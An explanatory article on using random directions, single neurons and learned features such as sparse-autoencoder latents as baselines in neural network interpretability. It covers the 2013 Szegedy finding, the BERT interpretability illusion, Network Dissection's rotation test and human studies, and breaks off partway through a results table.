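# Random directions, neurons and learned features as baselines in neural network interpretability

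## Neurons, directions and learned features

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent and how the network uses them to produce its output. Most of this work starts by choosing what to interpret, either a single neuron or a learned feature, which is a pattern across many neurons found by a learning method. A random direction is a pattern chosen without regard to meaning, which makes it a natural baseline. Researchers run the same test on the neuron or learned feature and on random directions, then compare the results. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, and random directions have since served as controls for many kinds of claims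 about what neurons and learned features mean or do.

### Activation space and the neuron basis

When a network processes an input, each neuron in a layer takes a value. The list of these values is the layer's *activation vector*. If the layer has *d* neurons, each input corresponds to a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called the layer's *activation space*.

A *direction* is a vector of length 1 in that space. An input's value on a direction is the dot product of the two lists, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Here is a made-up layer of three neurons and its response to three images.

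| Image | Activation vector | Value on (1, 0, 0) | Value on (0, 0, 1) | Value on (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| B | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | (1, 1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |

For image A, the value in the last column is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives the value of the first neuron. Each neuron is therefore a direction with a 1 in its own place and zeros everywhere else. These *d* directions make up the *neuron basis*.

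Each direction also ranks the images. Image A ranks highest for the first neuron, while C ranks highest for (0.6, 0, 0.8). A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect its highest-ranked inputs and look for what they share. This procedure needs only a ranking, so it can be applied to any direction.

### Why the neuron axes might be special

The dot product does not depend on the choice of axes, but the network's own computation may. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The best-known is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone. If two neurons hold the values (3, −4), ReLU turns them into (3, 0). Rotating the axes by 90 degrees first gives the same point the coordinates (4, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (3, −4) instead of (3, 0), so the result depends on which axes the function acts along.

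*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis *privileged* when something in the architecture sets its axes apart in this way. A privileged basis makes the properties that a network represents more likely to line up with single neurons, but does not guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues hold that it only makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable when the basis is privileged.

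Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain spaces of both kinds. A transformer alternates attention blocks, which move information between positions in a text, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each position on its own. The hidden layer of an MLP block applies its nonlinearity neuron by neuron, so its basis is privileged. The blocks communicate through the *residual stream*, a running vector at each position from which every block reads and to which it adds its output. Reading and writing both go through weight matrices, and this makes the stream's axes look arbitrary. If *h* is the vector in the stream and *W* a matrix that reads from it, then for any rotation *R*

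W h = (W R⁻¹)(R h).

One could rotate a transformer's residual stream by folding a rotation *R* into every matrix that writes to it and the opposite rotation into every matrix that reads from it. The network would compute the same function in different coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) sets out this argument, which holds apart from a small dependence on the axes in the usual normalisation step. Trained transformers nonetheless show some alignment with the stream's axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attribute this to Adam, a common algorithm for updating weights during training, and the follow-up post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* attributes it to Adam outright.

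Individual neurons in an MLP layer are a stronger baseline than single coordinates in the residual stream. MLP neurons are serious candidates for meaningful units, so comparing a learned feature with them is a demanding test. There is much less reason to expect a single residual stream coordinate to do better than a random direction.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Even in a privileged basis, many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

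The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input such as "contains a cat", though there is no agreed definition. In Elhage and colleagues' account, each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. When features outnumber dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, and there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. Measuring one feature then also picks up traces of the others, which is called interference.

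Interference stays tolerable for two reasons. First, although a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *d*. Second, if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features are seldom present together. In the simplest case, two features share one dimension, with the first contributing +1 to the activation and the second −1. Applying a ReLU to the activation recovers the first feature, and applying a ReLU to its negative recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that, in this case, such a readout approaches perfect recovery as the features become rarer, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half the variance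 of each feature unexplained.

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but finding them does not establish superposition because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a rotation is enough to produce them. For example, two neurons might represent two features along the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). There are no more features than dimensions here. At strength 5, the first feature gives the activation vector (3, 4) and the second gives (−4, 3), so the second neuron responds to both. Projecting the activations onto the feature directions would separate the two features.

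The training objective can also favour mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron turns on for just one feature, the network predicts that feature's word perfectly but must guess among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is polysemantic and turns on for two features, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accordingly treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact.

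The hypothesis suggests that a random direction should be harder to describe than a true feature direction. If "cat" and "car" are features, then a direction halfway between them is a blend of the two, and a random direction will usually be a blend of a great many features. It is much less clear whether a random direction should be harder to describe than a polysemantic neuron, which is also a blend.

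### Sparse autoencoders

If activation vectors really are sums of a few feature directions out of many, it should be possible to work backwards and find the directions. The most widely used tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer that researchers train on the activation vectors of the network they want to understand. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of hidden values *f*, and the decoder turns those into a reconstruction *x̂*:

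f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each hidden unit of the SAE is called a *latent*. To compute a latent's activation, the SAE subtracts the offset *b_d* from *x*, takes the dot product with the latent's row of the encoder matrix *Wₑ*, adds the latent's bias from *bₑ*, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. When the activation is positive, the latent adds the direction in its column of the decoder matrix *W_d* to the reconstruction. There are usually far more latents than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

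Training minimises, on average over many activation vectors,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|.

The squared distance term favors accurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty grows with the total magnitude of the latent values, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the squared distance. Researchers usually fix the decoder columns at length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the columns to compensate.

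Two numbers summarise the outcome. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in activation vectors that the reconstruction captures, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. *L0* is the average number of latents active on one input. SAE designers want L0 to be small, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary training can't minimise it directly. The L1 penalty is used instead, but it also shrinks the values of the latents that do fire. Later variants control sparsity more directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit across a batch, so that some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and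 colleagues, 2024), zeroes any latent below a learned threshold and trains on L0 directly.

A latent has a cut-off as well as a direction. For example, a latent with the encoder row (0.6, 0, 0.8), a bias of −1.5 and no offset takes the value 0.5 on image A above, 0 on B and 0.7 on C. A direction alone gives a nonzero value on practically every input, so anyone comparing latents with random directions has to decide how to treat the random directions' low and negative values. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) include random directions among their baselines in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and set the negative values to zero.

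The SAE's training loss doesn't measure whether the latents are meaningful or what the original network does with the activations afterwards. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the whole space with directions, but would reveal no structure. Whether a real SAE's latents mean anything has to be tested separately.

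### What a random direction can test

Suppose human judges find a clear theme in the top inputs of 80 out of 100 latents. If they also find one for 78 out of 100 random directions, we learn almost nothing about the latents from this result, because directions that nobody selected pass the test about as often. If they find one for only 10 of the random directions, the result is strong evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to whole SAEs. If a metric reliably measures what an SAE has learned in training, a fully trained SAE should score clearly higher than one with some of its parts fixed at random values.

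Researchers in other sciences have learned the same lesson. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and got "significant" responses from a standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of comparisons. A control must go through exactly the procedure that produced the finding. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes any effect that a null direction then produces as "attributable to the procedure". The control must also resemble the chosen direction in the respects that don't matter to the claim, so it matters how the control is drawn.

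When a chosen direction only ties with random directions on a test, passing that test is no evidence that the chosen direction is special, though it may still be meaningful. The test may be so lenient that every direction passes, or the random directions may carry real structure because they overlap with real features.

Special in what sense, though? Claims about a direction come in at least three strengths, and one baseline rarely speaks to all of them. The weakest is that the direction *looks meaningful to people*: the inputs with high values on it share a property that someone can put into words. A stronger claim is that *the model uses it*, so that changing the activations along the direction changes the output in a way that fits the description. The strongest is that the direction is *one of the model's own units*, a part into which the computation really divides, and not merely one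 convenient description among many. (Shi and colleagues work with a finer scale of six levels.)

The three-neuron layer shows how a direction can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a unit in the next layer multiplies the three neurons' activations by 5, 1 and 0 and adds the results, and nothing else takes input from the layer. The third neuron might respond only to photographs of dogs, which people would find meaningful, but changing its value would have no effect downstream. Adding one unit of the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the activations raises the next layer's sum by 3, so the model does respond to that direction. But the effect comes entirely from the direction's overlap with the first neuron, and adding one unit along the first neuron alone would have raised the sum by 5. Most random directions would also have some effect, for the same reason.

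Testing whether a feature looks meaningful therefore requires random directions inspected in the same way, and testing whether it is useful requires random pushes of the same size. The claim that features are the model's own units is harder to make precise. Barez and colleagues treat part of it as a question of *identifiability*. They ask whether, if some true set of feature directions generated the activations, training would recover that set, up to the order and scale of its members, or just one of many sets that reconstruct the activations equally well. Bricken and colleagues decline to say whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. If a learned feature does no better than random directions, there is one less reason to think it is a unit of the model. Doing better doesn't establish that it is one, because the feature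 may still be a blend of the model's units, only better chosen than a random blend.

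## The 2013 finding that random directions look as meaningful as neurons

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared neurons with random directions in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The paper is now better known for its other finding, adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. The part on neurons takes up about a page and starts with how researchers had been interpreting them. In traditional computer vision, a single feature, such as a histogram of an image's colours, often meant something by itself. Researchers treated hidden neurons the same way, and interpreted each one by finding the images that activated it most.

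### The experiment

Szegedy and colleagues write φ(x) for the activation vector that a layer produces for an image x. Inspecting neuron *i* means looking at images x′ that reach, or come close to,

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, over all x in I.

Here *I* is a set of images held out from training, eᵢ is the direction of neuron *i*, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. "Arg max" picks out the image with the largest value. For the comparison, they replaced eᵢ with a random vector *v* and left everything else alone:

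x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩, over all x in I.

They first ran both searches on a network that reads handwritten digits, using the test images of MNIST, a standard digit collection. They then repeated the searches on AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset, using ImageNet's validation images. For each network, they printed four rows of top images for single neurons and four for random directions, and wrote a caption for each row.

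| Network | Captions for single neurons | Captions for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | lower round stroke; upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke; left, upper round stroke; diagonal straight stroke | upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke; lower left loop; round top stroke; right, upper round stroke |
| AlexNet | white flowers; postures; round, spiky flowers; round green or yellow objects | white, spread flowers; white dogs; spread shapes; dogs with brown heads |

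Without the column headings, it would be hard to tell the neuron captions from the random-direction captions. Each column has an either-or caption and one vague enough to fit many different images ("postures", "spread shapes"). Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting what a layer represents. They went further in the abstract, suggesting that the meaning in a network's high layers lies in the whole space rather than in single neurons.

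"Intriguing properties of neural networks" draws a parallel with word vectors. A word-vector model gives each word a list of numbers, and differences between these lists can track differences in meaning. For example, the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" gives the vector for "queen". This arithmetic works just as well after a rotation of the whole space, because the sums and differences rotate with the vectors. Single coordinates of word vectors are therefore unlikely to mean anything in particular.

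The parallel with word vectors is loose. Word-vector models of this kind use the vectors only through dot products, which don't change when all the vectors are rotated together, so no basis is privileged. AlexNet does have a privileged basis, because it applies a ReLU to each neuron separately. The "queen" result also concerns particular directions, such as the one from "man" to "woman", and gives no reason to expect a random direction to be meaningful.

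### What the comparison lacked

Sixteen captioned rows are thin evidence for a claim about any random direction. Szegedy and colleagues didn't score the rows, so we can't tell how well the images fit their captions or whether neurons did slightly better. They didn't report using outside judges or blinding. They also didn't explain how they chose the rows, though they said the adversarial images in the same paper were "strictly randomly chosen". The abstract mentions "various methods of unit analysis", but they describe only one, which is inspecting the top images.

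"Intriguing properties of neural networks" acknowledges that top images show what a layer treats as alike within one small part of the data, but don't explain how the layer behaves on the rest.

A year later, a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University noticed that the comparison had no control to measure how much meaning people would find in a random set of images of the same size. The group's slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"* (2014), point out that people are very good at finding links between random things, and cite an experiment in which people came up with themes such as "related to motel service" for random lists of words. Without the control, similar results for neurons and random directions might only show that people find themes in anything.

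Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran this control on text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They used the 768 numbers that the final layer of BERT, a Google language model, produces at a special marker in front of each sentence. For each neuron or random direction, they collected the ten highest-ranked sentences from one of four text collections. They mixed these sets with others made of ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing which kind it was.

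| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Picked at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The patterns the annotators saw were at least partly real, since the top sentences along a direction resemble one another much more than random sentences do. But this holds about equally for neurons and for random directions. Shi and colleagues conclude that a convincing description does not distinguish a neuron from a random direction in this setting.

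The samples are so small that a real gap of 15 percentage points in either direction would fit the counts. These "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's residual stream, so a tie is less surprising than it would be in AlexNet.

### Why top examples look alike along almost any direction

High layers of a trained classifier tend to place images of the same kind near one another. Suppose a layer does this for ten classes of 1,000 images each. Suppose also that, along any given direction, the ten class averages are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the values for images in each class are normally distributed around the class average with standard deviation 0.5.

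The largest of ten such averages has an expected value of 1.54, and the runner-up 1.00. The ten highest images of the leading class are its top 1%. In a normal distribution the top 1% starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the cut-off is about

1.54 + 2.33 × 0.5 ≈ 2.70.

To exceed 2.70, an image from the runner-up class must be (2.70 − 1.00) / 0.5 = 3.4 standard deviations above its class average. That happens about once in 3,000 images, so we should expect about 0.3 such images among the class's 1,000. The other eight classes contribute almost nothing. The top ten images therefore come almost entirely from one class, and anyone who looks at them will see a clear theme.

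This calculation doesn't depend on where the direction came from, so a neuron, a learned feature and a random direction would all produce a tidy top ten, as long as the class averages spread out along them. The leading class is ahead by only about half a unit, but the tails of a normal distribution fall off fast enough for that class to dominate the top ten.

The classes mix lower down the direction. The next table shows the expected class make-up of ten images taken from different parts of the same direction when all ten class averages are at their expected positions.

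| Value on the direction | Leading class | Runner-up | Other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2.70 | 9.7 | 0.3 | under 0.1 |
| Near 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Near 0 | under 0.1 | 0.3 | 9.7 |

Near 0, no class accounts for more than about two of the ten images. Suppose the leading class is dogs. Then 99% of the dogs fall below the cut-off, and most images with a value near 1 are not dogs, but an observer who saw only the top ten would call this a dog direction. Sampling from the whole range of activations would reveal the mistake.

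The effect depends on how well the layer separates the classes. If the scatter within each class is 1 instead of 0.5, the leading class still supplies about three quarters of the images above its own top-ten cut-off. With a scatter of 2, it supplies less than half. If the two highest class averages are close together by chance, the top ten will mix two classes, which may explain some either-or captions.

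In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examine a neuron in AlexNet. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarch butterflies. But the other 1,182 of the 1,241 butterfly images they tested fall outside the top 60, and 72 don't activate the neuron at all. They also found the activation level that best separates butterflies from other images. By their count, over 99% of the images above that level don't show butterflies.

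That last figure makes the neuron look worse than it is. Only about one image in 580 shows a monarch butterfly, so a cut-off that excluded nine tenths of the other images would still let through far more of them than there are butterflies. The neuron does favour butterflies, but it is a much poorer detector than its top 60 images suggest.

Bolukbasi and colleagues think something similar explains their BERT result. Sentences on similar subjects are close together in BERT's activation space, so a direction's top sentences, the ones farthest along it, are often one another's neighbours. They scored each direction from 0 to 1 on how closely the similarities among its top sentences matched those sentences' similarities to their nearest neighbours. The score averaged 0.026 for directions that annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for those they found meaningless. The difference is statistically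 significant, but both scores are very low, so they only weakly support the conclusion that the patterns come mainly from these clusters of similar sentences.

Their stronger evidence is that the patterns change with the data. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora are questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia report events and begin with a date, and those from novels describe people taking things out of pockets and bags. The annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four text collections. We would expect this from the ten-class example, because new data bring new clusters, and a different cluster may then lie farthest along the same direction.

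Asking people to predict instead of writing captions doesn't automatically solve the problem. In one common test, participants see images that activate a feature strongly and images that activate it least, and choose which of two new images has the feature. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the least activating images make it obvious that the feature does not detect corn. Participants can answer correctly by grouping similar images, even if they can't say what the feature responds to.

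### A result about networks or about the method?

The 2013 result could mean that neurons are no more meaningful than random directions, or only that we can't distinguish the two by their top examples. The ten-class example supports the second interpretation but doesn't settle the first. A neuron that reliably detects dogs and a random direction that happens to favour dogs could have the same top ten images, so we need another kind of evidence to find out whether neurons are more meaningful.

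In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks based on AlexNet from different random starting points and looked for matching neurons. If a network's neurons were arbitrary directions, a close match between single neurons in two networks would be a rare coincidence. In the first layer, the correlation between a neuron and its best match in another network ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, and the next four layers showed a similar range. They concluded that the networks represent things with a mixture of single neurons and small groups of neurons, a position between attributing meaning to individual units and attributing it to the space as a whole.

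Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether a network's performance depends on its particular axes in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to the first layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained the rest. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on. In a purely linear network, the later layers could learn to reverse the rotation. In this network, retraining could not make up for the rotation, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random, untrained weights.

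So the axes matter to the computation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the space matters. But this doesn't show that a person could describe what each neuron responds to, or that only one set of axes is correct. When Brown and colleagues matched neurons between separately trained networks, the match was worse than between two untrained networks, except at the narrowest widths. This seems to conflict with the near-perfect pairs that Li and colleagues found. This may be partly because Brown and colleagues averaged over all layers, which could hide a minority of excellent matches.

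Random directions can also look as meaningful as neurons because both carry real information. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five equal groups by their value on a neuron and checked whether each common word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This happened for 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs, depending on the text collection, compared with 1.7% when the groups were in random order. They report this only for neurons, so we know that BERT's neurons track word use, but not whether they track it better than random directions.

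*Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that random directions in image networks often seem interpretable to people, but less often than neurons do. It gives no counts, and the random directions it illustrates were hand-picked. A modest advantage for neurons is still compatible with the 2013 paper, since four rows of each kind per network could easily miss it.

### How later work used the claim

Some writers stayed close to the original claim. *I know it when I see it* (2017), an essay on visualisation, cites Szegedy and colleagues for the point that searching for meaningful features need not produce more meaningful pictures than searching for arbitrary ones. It also repeats the comparison with word vectors, where the meaning lies in the whole set of vectors.

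Other papers cite the 2013 paper for a different idea, that particular concepts have their own directions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) lists it among research showing that combinations of neurons may encode meaningful information, then measures how sensitive a model is to directions learned from examples of a concept. *FastCAV* (2025), which describes a faster way to find such directions, lists it with studies of concepts as linear directions. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) cites it for the success of single linear layers trained on a network's features. This use is closer to the other half of the 2013 paper, where Szegedy and colleagues trained a car classifier on a network's last layer to fool it with adversarial images.

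The experiment with random directions gives little support to the idea that concepts have their own directions. Even if "striped" has its own direction in a layer, a random vector will almost never point along it, so the coherent top images of random vectors don't show whether that direction exists. But because random vectors also have coherent top images, such images are poor evidence that a learning method has found the "striped" direction.

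Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took the original claim more literally in *Network Dissection*. They made it their default hypothesis, tested it by rotating the neuron basis, and rejected it.

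## What happens to interpretability when the neuron basis is rotated

If most directions in a layer were meaningful, a random rotation would change which concepts lined up with the axes, but the number of concepts would stay about the same. If training instead lines concepts up with single neurons, a rotation should blend them together and reduce the number. To test these predictions, Bau and colleagues needed a way to count concepts that didn't rely on anyone's impression of a row of images.

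### How Network Dissection counts concepts

The method works on convolutional networks, in which each neuron, or *unit*, applies the same small filter all over the image. This produces an activation map, a coarse grid of values showing where in the image the unit responds. Bau and colleagues compare these maps with Broden, a collection of images they assembled from existing datasets, with labels for 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the concept pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

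The procedure for a unit *k* has four steps.

1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold *T* that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of locations.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image, and mark the pixels where the value reaches *T*. These pixels are the unit's mask *M(x)* for image *x*.
3. For each concept *c*, compare the masks with the labelled regions *L(x)*. Divide the number of pixels that lie in both by the number that lie in either. The result is the *intersection over union*, or IoU:

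   IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Both sums run over the images that have at least one label of the same category as *c*.
4. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts among its labels, so ten units that all detect dogs count once. Bau and colleagues call this the number of unique detectors.

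A threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds, because the masks are so small that a high IoU is often impossible. If a unit's masks cover 0.5% of the pixels in the relevant images, the share of mask pixels that must fall on the concept to pass the threshold depends on how common the concept is.

| Share of pixels showing the concept | Share of the mask that must land on it | Highest possible IoU |
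|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 11.5% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 42% | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 100% | 0.04 |

A mask placed at random would have 0.5% of its area on the rarest of these concepts, so the required 7.7% is about fifteen times chance. A concept that fills at least an eighth of the pixels cannot have a detector.

### The rotation and its effect

Bau and colleagues applied the test to the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The training set, Places205, holds 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, such as kitchens and coasts. To rotate the layer, they filled a 256 × 256 matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution and made its columns perpendicular. The result, *Q*, is equally likely to be any rotation of the space. Multiplying the layer's activation vector *f(x)* by *Q* gives 256 new units, each a randomly weighted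 sum of the old ones.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original.

The rotated layer had lost no information. As with a rotated residual stream, the rest of the network gives exactly the same answers if it first undoes the rotation. Bau and colleagues only changed the axes along which they read the layer, so the later layers never received rotated values. In the experiment of Brown and colleagues, they did, because the rotation was inserted before the nonlinearity and left in place. Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability is separate from the ability to classify, and that researchers have to measure it separately.

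A simplified layer shows why a rotated unit, which blends many neurons, can fail to detect a concept that a single neuron detected. Suppose that the layer has 256 uncorrelated neurons, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that one of them jumps to 10 in response to a lamp. The squared weights in each new unit add up to 1, so the lamp neuron's weight is typically about 1/16, and a lamp moves the unit by only about 0.6. The unit still has a standard deviation of 1. If its values are roughly normal, its top 0.5% starts at about 2.6, so a lamp alone no longer brings the unit to that threshold. By contrast, a concept that raised 100 neurons by 5 each would move the activation vector a distance of 50 and a typical new unit by about 3, upwards in some units and downwards in others. The concepts that individual units still detect after a rotation should therefore be the ones that many neurons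 share.

Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations. A rotation of a 256-dimensional space turns 128 separate planes, each through its own angle. They wrote *Q^α* for the rotation that turns each plane through a fraction α of its angle, so α = 0 leaves the neuron basis unchanged and α = 1 is the full rotation. For a random *Q*, the average dot product between a new axis and the neuron it started from is about 0.90 at α = 0.25, 0.64 at α = 0.5 and 0.30 at α = 0.75. The number of detectors fell as the rotation grew. This rules out one unlucky set of axes as the cause of the whole effect, though a direction with an overlap of 0.90 is still mostly the original neuron.

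The 80% figure comes from one layer of one network, and the scoring could exaggerate it. The score counts different concepts, so it would fall even if the rotated units were all interpretable but kept detecting the same few common concepts. The cut-off could also exaggerate the figure, because a unit whose IoU drops from 0.06 to 0.03 loses its label altogether, even though its IoU has only halved. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs leave the ranking of networks unchanged, but the size of this gap could still depend on the cut-off.

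### Reconciling the rotation test with the 2013 claim

Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between neurons and random directions in AlexNet, while Bau and colleagues found five times as many concepts along the neurons. Both groups used the same architecture, but Szegedy's network was trained to classify objects and Bau's to classify scenes. Szegedy's 2013 claim was also about high layers in general, whereas Bau tested conv5, which has fully connected layers after it. Part of the disagreement could come from this difference in layers.

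How far each test goes beyond the very top images explains little of the rest. In the ten-class example of the previous section, the top 0.5% of images along a random direction would be 50 of the 10,000, and about 47 would still belong to the leading class. Treating whole images as pixels gives an IoU of 47/1,003, or 0.047, which just passes. If real concepts formed such tight and separate clusters, random directions would do well on both tests.

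A more likely explanation is that Network Dissection tests whether a unit matches regions within images, while a person judges a row of whole images. A direction that favours kitchens will have a coherent set of top images, whatever it responds to within them, but it gets the label "sink" only if its mask falls on the sinks. A blend of neurons that respond to sinks, cupboards and tiled floors could therefore look like a clear kitchen direction to a person and still match none of the three.

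The captions from 2013 also show how much the counting rule matters. Two of the four random directions in AlexNet had the captions "white dogs" and "dogs with brown heads". To a person, these are two meaningful directions, but Network Dissection might label both "dog" and count them as one detector. One neuron had the caption "postures", which isn't an object, part, scene, material, texture or colour, so that neuron might not count at all.

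The two results are therefore compatible. Random directions can have top images with an obvious theme, as the 2013 paper reported, even if far fewer of them respond to distinct things that have names. The rotation test does refute the stronger reading of the 2013 paper, that a layer's neurons are one arbitrary set of axes among many.

### Does the concept list favour neurons?

The rotated units may still respond to meaningful things that Broden doesn't list. Bau and colleagues concede that a unit which matches an unlisted concept will score badly. They also measured how often their labels fail for ordinary neurons. Raters saw 15 images for each unit, with the most activating patches highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same units in an earlier study. Zhou, Bau and colleagues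 (2017) report in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that the raters didn't know which were which. The results below are for units that people had found interpretable.

| Layer of AlexNet (Places205) | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
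| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

So the list does miss concepts, especially in the early layers. At conv5, raters accepted 71% of its labels. For unlisted concepts to explain the whole fall, the list would have to cover only about 14% of equally interpretable rotated units, a fifth of its rate for neurons. This comparison is rough because it ignores duplicate labels. Broden was compiled from existing datasets without reference to any network's neurons, so there is no obvious reason for so large a bias. If concepts with everyday names lie closer to neurons than other concepts do, that is a fact about the network rather than a flaw in the test, but it is a narrower finding than "neurons are more meaningful".

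The objection can't be dismissed entirely, because the raters judged only neurons. Nobody asked them to describe the rotated units in their own words.

The length of a concept list is also a poor guide to how many of its concepts can be detected. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) reports that the concepts in such datasets are often harder for networks to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. A concept that the layer barely represents is unlikely to have a detector in any basis, so the effective vocabulary may be much smaller than 1,197 entries.

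An open vocabulary would remove the fixed list, but how generously people judge labels would still be a problem. In the user study of *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 participants rated explanations for 60 neurons. They gave some "bird" explanations high marks for precision even though most of the images showed only heads or only wings. If people accept approximate labels this readily, comparing rotated units with neurons requires the same raters and instructions for both.

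### People compare neurons with learned directions

Some studies avoid labels by asking people to recognise what a unit's top images have in common. They mainly compare neurons with learned directions, with no random or rotated basis, so they can't repeat the rotation test. But they do show whether neurons are the most interpretable axes available.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these comparisons. It used the two-choice task from the previous section, where guessing is right half the time, with nine strongly activating images and nine contrasting ones. The study recruited 481 people, analysed the answers of 392 and tested 80 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each participant saw either neurons or learned directions.

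Colin and colleagues found the learned directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations as a sum of a few patterns with no negative entries. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's response to them. They kept the one that was most often the strongest across those images.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Neurons | Learned directions |
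|---|---|---|---|
| I: ResNet50, least activating images as contrast | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II: ResNet50, contrast images from similar categories | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
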